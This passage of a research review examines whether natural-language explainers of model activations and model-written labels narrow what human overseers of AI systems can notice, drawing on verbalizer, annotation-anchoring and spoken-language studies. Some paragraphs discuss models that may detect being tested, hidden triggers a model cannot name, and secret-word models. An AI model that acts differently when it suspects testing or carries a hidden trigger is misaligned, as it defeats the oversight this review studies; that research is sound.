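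Šekrst and Geld are more worried about cases where overseers have no such check. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the verbalizer mentions testing more often in situations that resemble tests, but a state that merely responded to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. Editing is also limited in a way that matters for an overseer's vocabulary, because it can test a concept that the verbalizer mentions but can't reveal one that the verbalizer always leaves out.

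SAE features offer some independent support for the NLA's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the features generally agreed with the descriptions, although the comparison was imprecise because the descriptions were often more specific. An SAE learns its features without any text from Claude, so it is unlikely to share errors that come from the warm start. But if the features' model-written labels and the NLA's descriptions both lack a word for something, they will agree even though both are incomplete.

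Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also advise readers to look for themes and give little weight to single details. Themes are true more often than details. They also tend to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, and claims that recur are more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld's explanation is that true claims about a text tend to be closest to its subject, and that deleting false claims on the same subject also hurts the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Whatever the explanation, training seems to push only weakly toward truth, since the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout.

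The advice makes an overseer less likely to believe something false, but it also leads her to rely only on the general parts of the descriptions. If two activations differ only in a detail, she will treat them as the same.

### Whether the concepts come from the explainer too

There is good evidence that a verbalizer inherits its style from its starting text, and some evidence, from one small model, that it also inherits much of its truthfulness from that text. It is much less certain what concepts it inherits.

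Several results show that verbalizers can report things their starting text could not have supplied. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The verbalizers had learned only from the original versions of these models, but they stated the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in the text. They could sometimes have worked out the word from the hints, so some successes may not come from the model's hidden knowledge.

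Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA could even help a model report what it had failed to report unaided. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen guessed better from the NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the document. An overseer who relied on Qwen's answers to the document would have missed distinctions that were in the NLA's descriptions. The advantage may shrink with better models, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone.

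The verbalizers for Claude also mention things outside the ten kinds of features in the warm-start prompt, such as a suspected test or a hidden grader. But a verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes, so it already has these concepts from earlier training. This makes it hard to tell whether a description comes from the activation or from the verbalizer itself. Denamganaï cites research by Li and colleagues in which the descriptions often reflected the knowledge of the model that wrote them rather than that of the model under study.

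There is also evidence that training limits what a verbalizer can express. Chalnev's *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a similar method, developed independently. Its verbalizer learned from questions and answers about activations and from predicting nearby words, without summaries by Claude. Given a story in which Alice hands apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles, keeping the structure but changing the details.

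On arithmetic problems, the verbalizer mostly gave numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was. Yet on problems of medium difficulty, a simple classifier could read the answer's first digit from the same activations with perfect accuracy, so the verbalizer's stock answers left out information that the activations contained. Of all these results, this comes closest to the narrowing that overseers might worry about.

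At first, the same verbalizer identified the language of a text with 51 to 55 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. After Chalnev added texts in several languages to the training data, a new version scored 79 to 86 percent. Noticing and filling this gap required already knowing that languages differ. An overseer can't run a comparable test for a concept she has never thought of.

More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more informative. Bazzani and Mossing tracked how often their verbalizers gave various kinds of useful information. Every kind became more frequent in the first 100 steps. After that, descriptions became less informative about the method a model might have used to solve a math problem and about when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may contribute too little to reconstruction,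 so the verbalizer replaces it with information that contributes more.

Some things may be impossible for any verbalizer to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger, a phrase that sets off unwanted behavior. The model may be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can detect it, and a verbalizer made from that model might be unable to name it too.

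None of these studies counted the distinct concepts that a verbalizer uses. Bazzani and Mossing came closest by testing 58 artificially added concepts, but they reported the average rate at which the verbalizer mentioned them. An average of 50% could mean that it mentioned every concept half the time, or that it always mentioned 29 of them and never the other 29. The Carthage runs followed a single topic, and the run with false statements measured accuracy. Neither would have revealed it if Claude's summaries had left the Qwen verbalizers unable to describe, say, a model's intentions.

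## Experiments on people who work from model-written labels

An overseer may notice things that an explainer leaves out if she still looks beyond its descriptions. No published experiment seems to have tested this on people who oversee AI systems for a living, so the best evidence comes from research on qualitative coding, in which a researcher reads each passage of an interview or document, gives it a short label and then groups similar labels into themes. The labels, with their definitions and rules for applying them, form a codebook. Someone who reads a chatbot's transcripts and names what went wrong does much the same job.

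The analogy between researchers and overseers works better for transcripts than for features. A researcher who doubts a label can reread the interview, but an overseer who doubts a feature label can check only the texts that activate the feature, which may not show what the feature does. Researchers also mostly look for recurring themes, while an overseer may care most about a failure that occurs once in ten thousand conversations. And the experiments lasted only minutes or hours, so they could hardly show whether people gradually stop thinking of a concept.

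### Four experts draw up lists of topics

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing whether a model's suggestions change which concepts people come up with. They recruited four policy experts to analyze interviews about AI policy in India, and used an early 2024 version of GPT-4 to make the suggestions. In the first stage, each expert wrote a list of topics with definitions. Two received a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had found in the four transcripts, and copies of the transcripts with each paragraph's topics marked by GPT-4. The other two worked without suggestions. Each pair then met to merge its lists.

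| | First expert | Second expert | Topics in common | Different topics in total | Merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 14 | 21 | 8 | 27 | 27 |
| With suggestions | 14 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 12 |

Judging by the merged lists, the suggestions cut the number of topics by more than half. The individual lists differed much less between the pairs, and one expert in each pair wrote 14 topics. More than half of the final gap came from the meetings, where the unassisted pair kept all 27 of its topics and the assisted pair cut its 20 to 12.

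Choi and colleagues report that the assisted experts mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and rarely added their own. They may have done the same during the merging. But there was only one pair in each condition, so these two people may have just preferred short lists. Some of the transcripts assigned to the experts may also have contained more topics than others.

The suggestions don't seem to have made the two assisted experts think more alike. Their lists shared 6 of 20 topics, or 30 percent, and the unassisted experts' lists shared 8 of 27, which is also 30 percent.

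All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list covered 15 of them in some form but omitted five that the unassisted pair considered important: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. If all four experts had started from the model's list, some of these five might never have come up.

Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as infrequent and easy to overlook, though civil society advocacy had 16.4 percent coverage in the first set of transcripts. The description does fit policing and surveillance, which had 6 percent coverage and which the experts adamantly defended in the final discussion. An overseer would likewise have reason to keep a label for a rare but serious failure.

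They also call the model's topics too general, but their counts are mixed evidence for this. The experts split a broad model topic in two cases and combined two or more model topics into one in five others. Some of the combined topics had overlapping definitions, so the longer list did not necessarily make more distinctions.

The experts talked through their reasoning as they worked. According to notes from the sessions, the assisted pair questioned the model's broad labels at first but grew more comfortable with them over time, finding that the labels matched many of their own thoughts. This could be an early sign of the narrowing that critics fear, or the experts may have decided on reflection that the labels were good enough.

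### Choosing from a fixed list

In the second stage, the experts assigned the 20 final topics to the paragraphs of four new transcripts. Each expert labeled one transcript alone and another in which GPT-4 had already marked its choices. Every expert agreed with GPT-4 more on the pre-marked transcript. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.439 to 0.715.

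The experts also contributed less of their own. Without suggestions, about 42 percent of the topics they assigned were ones GPT-4 had not assigned to that paragraph. With suggestions, that share fell to about 21 percent.

Speed rose 133 percent, from 96.4 to 225.0 words per minute. That figure excludes one of the four experts, who had been interrupted and worked faster without suggestions. Including that expert lowers the gain to about 64 percent.

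Choi and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to anchoring. The suggestions influenced the experts, since the same people agreed with the model much less when they worked alone. It is unclear whether this made the labels worse, because nobody checked the disputed paragraphs afterward. Some suggestions may have included topics that the experts would have overlooked.

A larger experiment also found that suggestions moved people's labels toward the model's, but they didn't make people faster. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label quotes from community conversations. The main part used 200 quotes about vaccine decisions in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic and a fixed list of 20 labels written by community workers. Some people saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's labels as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as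 highlighted answers. Five people labeled each quote in each condition.

Unassisted workers took 54 seconds per quote on average, and those with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79. The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community, but did no better on questions that checked their understanding of the task.

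Seeing GPT-4's suggestions moved the workers' labels much closer to the model's. Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87 percent, whether or not the workers knew the suggestions came from AI.

The shift changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Unassisted workers found "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, which made it the least common personal motive for getting vaccinated. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19, which tied it for second. If the labels had been kinds of chatbot failure, a similar shift might have changed what an overseer investigated first.

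As in Park and colleagues' study, the fixed list would hide any loss of concepts, because workers who noticed a motive that wasn't on it couldn't label it, with or without suggestions. Agreement with a model also doesn't necessarily reduce variety, since here it made one of the rarest labels more common.

However, people can begin to use a word differently. GPT-4 and the unassisted workers applied the label "health education and support" to largely different quotes. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model may have interpreted the label differently. If so, workers who followed its suggestions adopted its meaning. An overseer could keep searching for "deception" as before while gradually adopting the explainer's meaning of the word.

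### How assisted labels flatter the model

Researchers often measure a model's accuracy by comparing its labels with people's, but the comparison is circular if the people saw the model's labels first. Suppose a model applies a label to ten quotes, and unassisted people apply it to five of those and five others. The model's F1 score is then 0.5. F1 combines the share of the model's choices that people agree with and the share of people's choices that the model found. If people who see the model's suggestions instead accept eight of the ten and add only three quotes of their own, the score rises to 0.76, although the model's labels haven't changed.

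Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A developer who tested an explainer against labels that people had written with its help would overestimate its performance in the same way.

Using a second model might not reveal the problem. Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's, well above either model's score against labels from unassisted people. This fits the finding that different models tend to make similar choices.

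Agreement among people also becomes harder to interpret. All five workers agreed on 8 percent of GPT-4's proposed labels when they worked alone and 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted. Researchers usually take agreement as a sign that labels are reliable, but much of the agreement here came from showing everyone the same answers. *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (2025) describes a similar result from an earlier tool, CoAIcoder, whose suggestions increased speed and agreement but risked "shallow agreement," in which people adopt the AI's suggestions instead of interpreting the text themselves.

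*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a very small example involving open-ended judgments. Four people who worked from the same AI-written critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. An overseer who saw only the first four ratings would not know that someone might have had serious objections.

The models in both labeling experiments are now old, and suggestions from newer ones may be closer to what people would have chosen anyway. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), a researcher's agreement on a shared codebook was 0.80 with GPT-5.2 and 0.76 with Claude 4.5. But the task was different, and the researchers had revised the codebook after the models' first attempt, which may have raised the agreement. Better suggestions also give people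 less reason to look for what the suggestions leave out.

### Which errors people catch

An overseer who reviews an explainer's labels is supposed to correct the bad ones. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a randomized experiment with 2,784 people to study what affects whether reviewers correct errors. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that was presented as AI-extracted but chosen by the researchers, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

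Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The extra work made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. They let more errors through, but their overall accuracy was no lower (68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others). An overseer who rejects a label usually faces more work than this, because she has to think of a better one.

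Participants who had expressed skepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 percent of typing errors and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31 percent of the errors they couldn't spot without understanding the rules for which figures counted.

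Bad feature labels probably resemble the last group. An overly broad label, such as "plural nouns", may be even harder to catch because it isn't false.

Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it doesn't show how people would have done alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters with and without assistance as they checked factual claims a model was unsure about. On these claims, the model was right 60 percent of the time and unassisted people 69.3 percent. Raters tended to rely too much on the model when they saw its verdict with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning. Search results without a verdict didn't cause over-reliance, but they didn't help either, possibly because raters ignored them.

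People can still tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions it had low confidence on. They adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Both experiments deliberately used cases that were difficult for the model, so relying on it may be more justified in easier cases. But an overseer's most important cases may well be among the difficult ones, so she might do better to write her own label before seeing the model's.

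### Lists that people and models made separately

Anchoring would narrow an overseer's vocabulary only if the model's labels were less varied than her own. Several researchers have compared labels that people and models produced independently, and the results depend heavily on the model and how the researchers used it.

Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, had Mistral 7B, a small open model, label Danish interviews about family life. On five passages, the model wrote 6 labels, 4 of them unique, while each of three researchers wrote 8 to 10, with 8 or 9 unique. Five passages are too few to show much, and the model's lower total may partly explain why it had fewer unique labels.

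The model's themes were much broader than the researcher's. For 291 passages, one researcher sorted labels into 19 themes, and the model sorted its own into 10. The model's largest theme contained 148 labels, almost a third of its total, while the researcher's largest had 54, or about 14 percent. Some of the model's groupings were also odd. Its theme "Struggles in Education" included a label about limited access to child healthcare, and someone looking for healthcare would be unlikely to find it there.

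The procedure may have caused much of this merging. The model drew up its first themes from 12 random labels, then tried to fit the remaining labels into those themes one by one. It added themes only after 20 labels had failed to fit. A person following the same procedure might also have ended up with a few large themes. Even so, two experts rated the model's labels for the five passages slightly higher than the researchers' labels for capturing what the passages meant (3.40 versus 3.13 out of 5).

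In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025), four experts also preferred model-written labels, choosing them 58 times out of 95. They compared labels for 24 passages from interviews with software engineers, without knowing which ones came from a model. Much of the preference came from one expert, who chose the model's labels 20 times out of 23. The other three chose them 38 times out of 72, or 53 percent.

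Martinez Montes and colleagues suspect that the model benefited from writing concise, well-phrased labels, though these sometimes missed what a speaker meant. The evaluators rated model-written labels on eight criteria and gave the lowest marks for balancing surface and deeper meaning. They also complained that some labels broke a single experience into too many pieces, the opposite of the merging in the Danish study.

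*Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts with six small open models. Experts often rated human labels more highly, even though some models' labels were closer to a reference that several coders had agreed on. Ratings of individual labels are therefore weak evidence of which list an overseer should use, and they can't show what a list leaves out.

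*AttenTrack* (2025), a study of what distracts phone users, compared a model's list of themes with the researchers' own. About 86 percent of the model's themes matched the researchers', but only 56 percent of the researchers' themes appeared in the model's list. An overseer who checked the model's themes one at a time would find little to object to, and would have no reason to suspect that 44 percent of the researchers' themes were missing unless someone had also made a list by hand.

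### The codebooks that current models write

Newer models may draw more distinctions, so experiments with models from 2024 may understate how many labels today's models would offer. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models write codebooks for six sets of workplace interviews. Every model received the same 15 interviews from each set and the same instructions to write no more labels than necessary, with a maximum of 30. GPT-4.1 wrote 15.0 labels on average, while Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote 24.8 and DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25.0. The three oldest models wrote the three shortest lists.

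Codebooks with more labels did not always cover more of the passages. DeepSeek's labels applied to 66 percent of the passages, while Opus 4.8's, at about 22 per codebook, applied to 74 percent.

The models' labels also made different distinctions, so an analyst with either list could count things that the other did not separate. On workload, Opus 4.8 had separate labels for working hours, the causes of heavy workloads, recovery time, stress and whether the workload was sustainable. GPT-4.1 had only three labels, but one covered fragmented work and switching between tasks, which had no label of its own in Opus's list.

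Models also differed in whether they gave their labels a scale, such as low to high. In one set, Haiku 4.5 gave a scale to 15 of its 16 labels, while DeepSeek gave one to none of its 27. If the labels described chatbot failures, an overseer using a list like DeepSeek's could count cases of flattery but not separate mild cases from severe ones.

When Tamme and colleagues had all the models apply the same codebook, agreement between repeated runs of the same model averaged 0.78 to 0.91, but agreement between different models was only about 0.69.

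Tamme and colleagues' results show that the choice of model affects which distinctions are available before anyone starts labeling. However, each model wrote just one codebook per set, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The study also had no codebook written by people, so it doesn't show whether current models draw fewer distinctions than a researcher would.

### When suggestions add something

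Models sometimes notice things that people have missed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist said Claude 4.5 had made a good point that the human reviewers missed, and another said the same of a major issue it had raised. A third found the AI reviews very good on technical matters but thought some points in the human reviews could come only from years of experience. These individual remarks don't establish how often models catch what people miss.

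Researchers who label interviews report similar benefits. Some participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) thought models could encourage broader thinking and suggest other ways to organize themes. Several of Choi and colleagues' experts said the suggestions had improved their efficiency or prompted deeper thought. But people may feel that suggestions broadened their thinking even when they wrote fewer topics of their own, so these reports should be checked against what people produce.

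Few experiments have done this with recent models. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026) made the right kind of comparison by having people create labels both by hand and with a model, but it had only four sessions. Nobody seems to have repeated Choi and colleagues' first stage with a current model and enough people to separate the effect of suggestions from differences between individuals.

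*Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* (Zahra, 2026), a small classroom study, provides the clearest case of a model adding a distinction. Two people sorted 50 messages that students had sent to an AI teaching assistant, using a codebook of ten labels. GPT-5 sorted the same messages with that codebook but added its own label, "calculation check," for students who submitted finished work and asked whether the numbers were right. It gave 28 percent of the messages this label. The human coders had divided those messages between general and specific requests for improvement, so their labels did not show what the messages had in common.

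GPT-5 also added a label for checking citations, and Zahra included both in the full codebook. The human coders may have noticed the same patterns, but they were using the ten labels they had been trained on. If they had been free to add labels, as GPT-5 was, they might have added these or others that GPT-5 missed.

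## Observation of human speech: whether people adopt the words models favor

Studies of everyday speech cover years rather than a single labeling session, so they can show whether a model's words stay in use. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT since its release in November 2022, and researchers can check whether the words it uses unusually often have become more common in conversation. Speech is better evidence than writing because a writer can paste in a sentence containing "delve" without adopting the word.

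### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for the words models favor. Their revised version covers 824,634 English-language episodes from 2017 to April 2026, all conversations that a classifier judged unscripted.

To find out which words ChatGPT favors, researchers had several GPT models edit human-written texts, then compared the words before and after. "Delve" ranked first among the words the models favored. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold.

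A word can also become more common for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Yakura and colleagues therefore used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison words that estimates how common a word would have been without ChatGPT:

ŷ(t) = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + wₙyₙ(t)

Here each y(t) is the share of episodes in month t that contain one comparison word, and each w is that word's weight. The weights can't be negative and they add up to 1. The researchers chose the weights that made the weighted average match the share for "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before ChatGPT's release, then applied the same weights to the months afterward. For example, if two words each have a weight of one half and appear in 3 percent and 2 percent of episodes after the release, the estimate for "delve" is 2.5 percent. If "delve" actually appears in 3.5 percent, its share is 40 percent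 above the estimate.

Yakura and colleagues compared "delve" with words that had similar histories but different meanings. They excluded the words closest in meaning because people switching to "delve" from a word like "explore" would make that word less common, which would distort the comparison. They also used only words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids.

The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its estimate.

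| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample not limited to a category | +9% | −35% |

The rise of "delve" in science and technology podcasts is unlikely to be chance. The researchers ran the same procedure on 100 comparison words, treating each as if ChatGPT had favored it, and none departed from its estimate as sharply as "delve" did. In sports podcasts, "delve" was 7 percent below its estimate, so the influence had not reached every kind of conversation.

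Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 rose relative to their estimates in the first 18 months, 13 of them clearly. "Boast," "meticulous" and "showcase" have kept their gains. Yet the words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. People seem to have adopted some new favorites without giving up old ones, which is not homogenization in the sense of using fewer distinct words.

### Mugs and cups

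Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change how someone speaks, which podcasts can't show. Participants played 12 rounds of a game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures and they had to find it. The chatbot always used one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair." After each round, participants described the picture aloud themselves.

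Participants used a word 61 percent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17 percent of the time if the chatbot had used the alternative. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58 and 23 percent. Some may have kept to the game's vocabulary on purpose, since they were describing the pictures for a future player. But when they chose which word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time.

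The effect was about as large as earlier studies found in conversations between people. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found a similar result in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. People moved toward the model's style about as much as they would toward another person's, while the model moved toward theirs far more than a person would.

An overseer is therefore probably no more likely to pick up an explainer's words than a colleague's. But thousands of overseers with different colleagues might consult the same few explainers. An explainer that answers questions in a chat could partly offset this shared influence by using each overseer's own terms. Feature labels can't adapt to each overseer, because the explainer writes them before anyone asks a question.

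### Why a smaller study found no significant rise in "delve"

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of conversation from 17 science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. They looked for 34 words that AI is known to overuse and found 20. Fourteen had become more common, five of them significantly ("surpass," "boast," "strategically," "align" and "significant"). Six had become less common, two of them significantly ("crucial" and "realm"). Use of the 20 words rose on a weighted average, while 87 synonyms showed no clear change. Anderson and colleagues call the convergence moderate and selective.

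Even "moderate" may overstate the increase. By the study's figures, combined use of the 20 words rose 4 percent, from about 214 to 223 uses per million words. The words that rose most were rare, and declines among common words nearly canceled out their gains.

The frequency of "delve" rose from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million. This 47 percent increase is very close to the 44 percent that Yakura and colleagues found in the larger study, but it was not statistically significant, mainly because this collection is smaller. It contains only about 30 uses of the word before ChatGPT and 50 after, a difference that can easily arise by chance. The same is true of "meticulous," which more than doubled, but from about five uses.

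The studies also measured different things. Yakura and colleagues counted the episodes in which a word appeared at least once, and reported the months when "delve" was near its peak. Anderson and colleagues counted every use and averaged over 2023 to 2025, which includes some of the decline. More than a quarter of the words in their data came from a single show, *Lex Fridman*, so one host's habits could have affected the result. When Yakura and colleagues removed the podcasts that used "delve" most, the rise they had found hardly changed.

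Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT. Several of the words were already becoming more common, and "align" may have risen because podcasts now discuss AI alignment. The synthetic control used by Yakura and colleagues addresses much of this problem. They also repeated their analysis with earlier months in place of ChatGPT's release date and found no similar change until their window reached the actual release date. They can't rule out that ChatGPT also affected the comparison words, which would make their estimates less accurate.

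Neither study can rule out that some of the words came from a script. Podcasts contain advertisements and prepared introductions, some of which a chatbot may have written. Yakura and colleagues judged whether an episode was scripted from its middle section, so a "delve" in an AI-written introduction would apparently still count. The studies also did not identify which speakers used chatbots. A guest might have picked up "delve" from an article or a colleague rather than directly from a chatbot.

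### What made "delve" fall again

"Delve" began to decline around the middle of 2024, after newspapers and social media had identified it as a sign of AI text. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoided it because they did not want to sound like a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues report a similar "delve-pushback" in biomedical abstracts, where the word fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to 15 in early 2025. This avoidance is also consistent with Juzek and Ward's first experiment, in which raters tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence.

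The models changed at the same time, which complicates this explanation. Each new GPT model used "delve" less than the last, and GPT-5 uses it slightly less than people do. Hearing the word less often could explain why people returned to their old habits, but not why they now use it less than the estimate for a world without ChatGPT. It seems unlikely that people are imitating the newer models by avoiding the word, because the words that ChatGPT avoided in its first 18 months did not become rarer in speech.

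In the sample that wasn't limited to one category, "delve" had barely risen, yet it fell further below its estimate than in any of the specialized categories. People may have learned to avoid the word without ever adopting it. The size of this gap is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −57 to −7 percent, and the estimate is less reliable by 2026 because it comes from a mix of words fitted to the years before 2023. Still, deliberate avoidance is the best explanation so far for at least part of the fall.

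### Whether an overseer would notice a technical label

Even if people drop a word once they recognize it as a chatbot's, overseers might not do the same with the labels an explainer uses most, because those labels may be harder to notice. "Delve" was rare in ordinary speech, so it stood out when it became common. A label such as "legal text" is an ordinary phrase, and nobody remembers how often people applied it to features before explainers existed. In the picture game, only 15 of 496 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice, although it never varied.

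"Delve" is also easy to replace, since "explore" works in almost any sentence. But an overseer who avoids "sycophancy" may lose the ability to find the features or transcripts the explainer has filed under that word. And technical terms carry little stigma, because using the standard label makes her sound competent.

Unlike the people in the game, overseers know that a model wrote the labels, so some of them may look for repetition. But it took McCann's count to show how often human experts had written "plural nouns."

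Noticing that a label is overused might not help much, because someone tired of "sycophancy" could switch to "people-pleasing" without drawing any finer distinctions.

### From words to concepts

The speech studies count words in general conversation, and a person can switch from one word to another, such as from "cup" to "mug", without losing a concept. None of the studies followed specialists or looked at terms that sort a subject into categories, such as names for kinds of chatbot failure.

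Sharing a word doesn't guarantee sharing a concept. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study that found between 5 and 13 distinct meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that everyone else meant the same thing. Two overseers who adopt an explainer's word "deception" could still look for different things.

Words can affect what people perceive and remember, but some of the best-known effects have turned out smaller or less general than they first seemed. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers tell two blues apart faster when the shades fall on opposite sides of that boundary. The advantage disappears if they do a verbal task at the same time. Several later experiments did not support an extension of the idea, that such effects are stronger on the right side of the visual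 field.

Describing something can also make it harder to recognize. In the original experiments, people who described a face they had seen in a video were 22 to 25 percentage points less likely to identify it correctly later. When 31 laboratories repeated the test and had people describe the face right after the video, the difference was 4 points. When 22 laboratories had people wait 20 minutes before describing it, as in one of the original experiments, the difference was 16 points.

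### Whether a name helps people learn a category

Existing words can make a new category easier to find. In *Finding categories through words*, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) had people sort circles made of three colors into two groups and told them after each try whether they were right. One color always identified the group. Half of the 50 participants saw colors that are easy to name, such as blue and orange. The others saw colors that people describe in many different ways, such as a mustard shade that only 7 percent of people call "mustard."

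People were right 84.0 percent of the time with the easily named colors and 67.7 percent with the others. The easily named colors that identified the group also looked more different from each other, so the researchers repeated the experiment with two easily named colors that looked more alike than the hard-to-name ones. The gap was smaller, with people right 82.7 percent of the time with the easily named colors and 75.0 percent with the others. Five more experiments with colors and shapes showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people learn such rules by testing guesses, and "it's the red ones" is easier to come up with than "it's the pinkish-purplish ones." Zettersten and colleagues (2023) later found that easy names gave adults a large advantage and children a smaller one.

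It is less clear that giving people a new name helps. In a 2007 experiment by Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland, people learned to tell two kinds of alien apart faster if they also saw or heard the made-up names "leebish" and "grecious," which gave no extra information. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated the experiment online with 76 adults and found no faster learning with names. People who saw written names did slightly worse than people who saw none, though the difference could be due to chance. In a 2026 preprint, *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams call this result a failure to replicate.

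The failure to find a benefit is not decisive, because each condition had only 19 people and Kaicher's 2025 analysis treated each person's nine blocks of trials as unrelated. Differences between people therefore counted as noise, which may have hidden a small benefit.

Whether a name helps may also depend on how well it fits. *How to Best Name a Place?*, a study of route learning, found that people remembered intersections more easily when the names described what was visible there, and that arbitrary names could be worse than none. In the computer model described in *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, a label likewise speeds up learning if it raises the right expectations about a category and slows it down otherwise.

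A label can also direct attention. According to *Categorization in infancy*, infants learned a new category with or without a label. The label drew their attention to what the category's members had in common, while infants without one attended more to how the members varied. If adults respond similarly, an overseer who reads "plural nouns" above a set of texts may notice the plurals and miss that all the texts are algebra.

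People can use a category without being able to name it. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* (Benn, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Participants saw 20 pictures at a time and picked out those that fit a category, such as objects that hold water. One person who could name only 14 pictures on a standard naming test of up to 60 pictures was right on 98 percent of pictures for broad categories and 95 percent for categories based on a single feature. Healthy adults did about as well. Two other participants with severe naming problems scored between 89 and 93 percent. Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because only four of the 20 pictures were correct and choosing none would have scored 80 percent.

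In a second experiment, three of five people with severe naming problems had particular difficulty with single-feature categories. Brain scans of healthy adults showed little activity in language areas during either kind of sorting, so Benn and colleagues attribute the difficulty to damage in nearby areas that control attention.

These results are compatible with Zettersten and Lupyan's because the tasks were different. Benn and colleagues told people which category to look for, and most could then apply it whether or not they could name the objects. Zettersten and Lupyan's participants had to work out the category for themselves, and the words available to them made a difference. An overseer looking for an unknown kind of failure is closer to the second group, but her task is harder because those participants knew that a rule existed and learned after every guess whether they were right.

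## Practice: tests and audits written by models

Overseers look for unknown failures mainly by running tests, and language models now write many of those tests. In a model-written evaluation, a language model writes the questions or scenarios used to test an AI system. To make one, a person names a trait, such as a desire for power, defines it and writes a few example questions. A model then writes hundreds more, and people or another model discard the bad ones.

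Gaps can arise either in the list of traits to test or in the tests a model writes for each trait. If nobody lists flattery, no test will cover it. If somebody lists it but the model writes only tests about student essays, flattery of a user's business plan goes untested. These gaps need separate fixes, a longer list of traits for the first and a model that writes more varied tests for the second.

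### Questions from people and from a model

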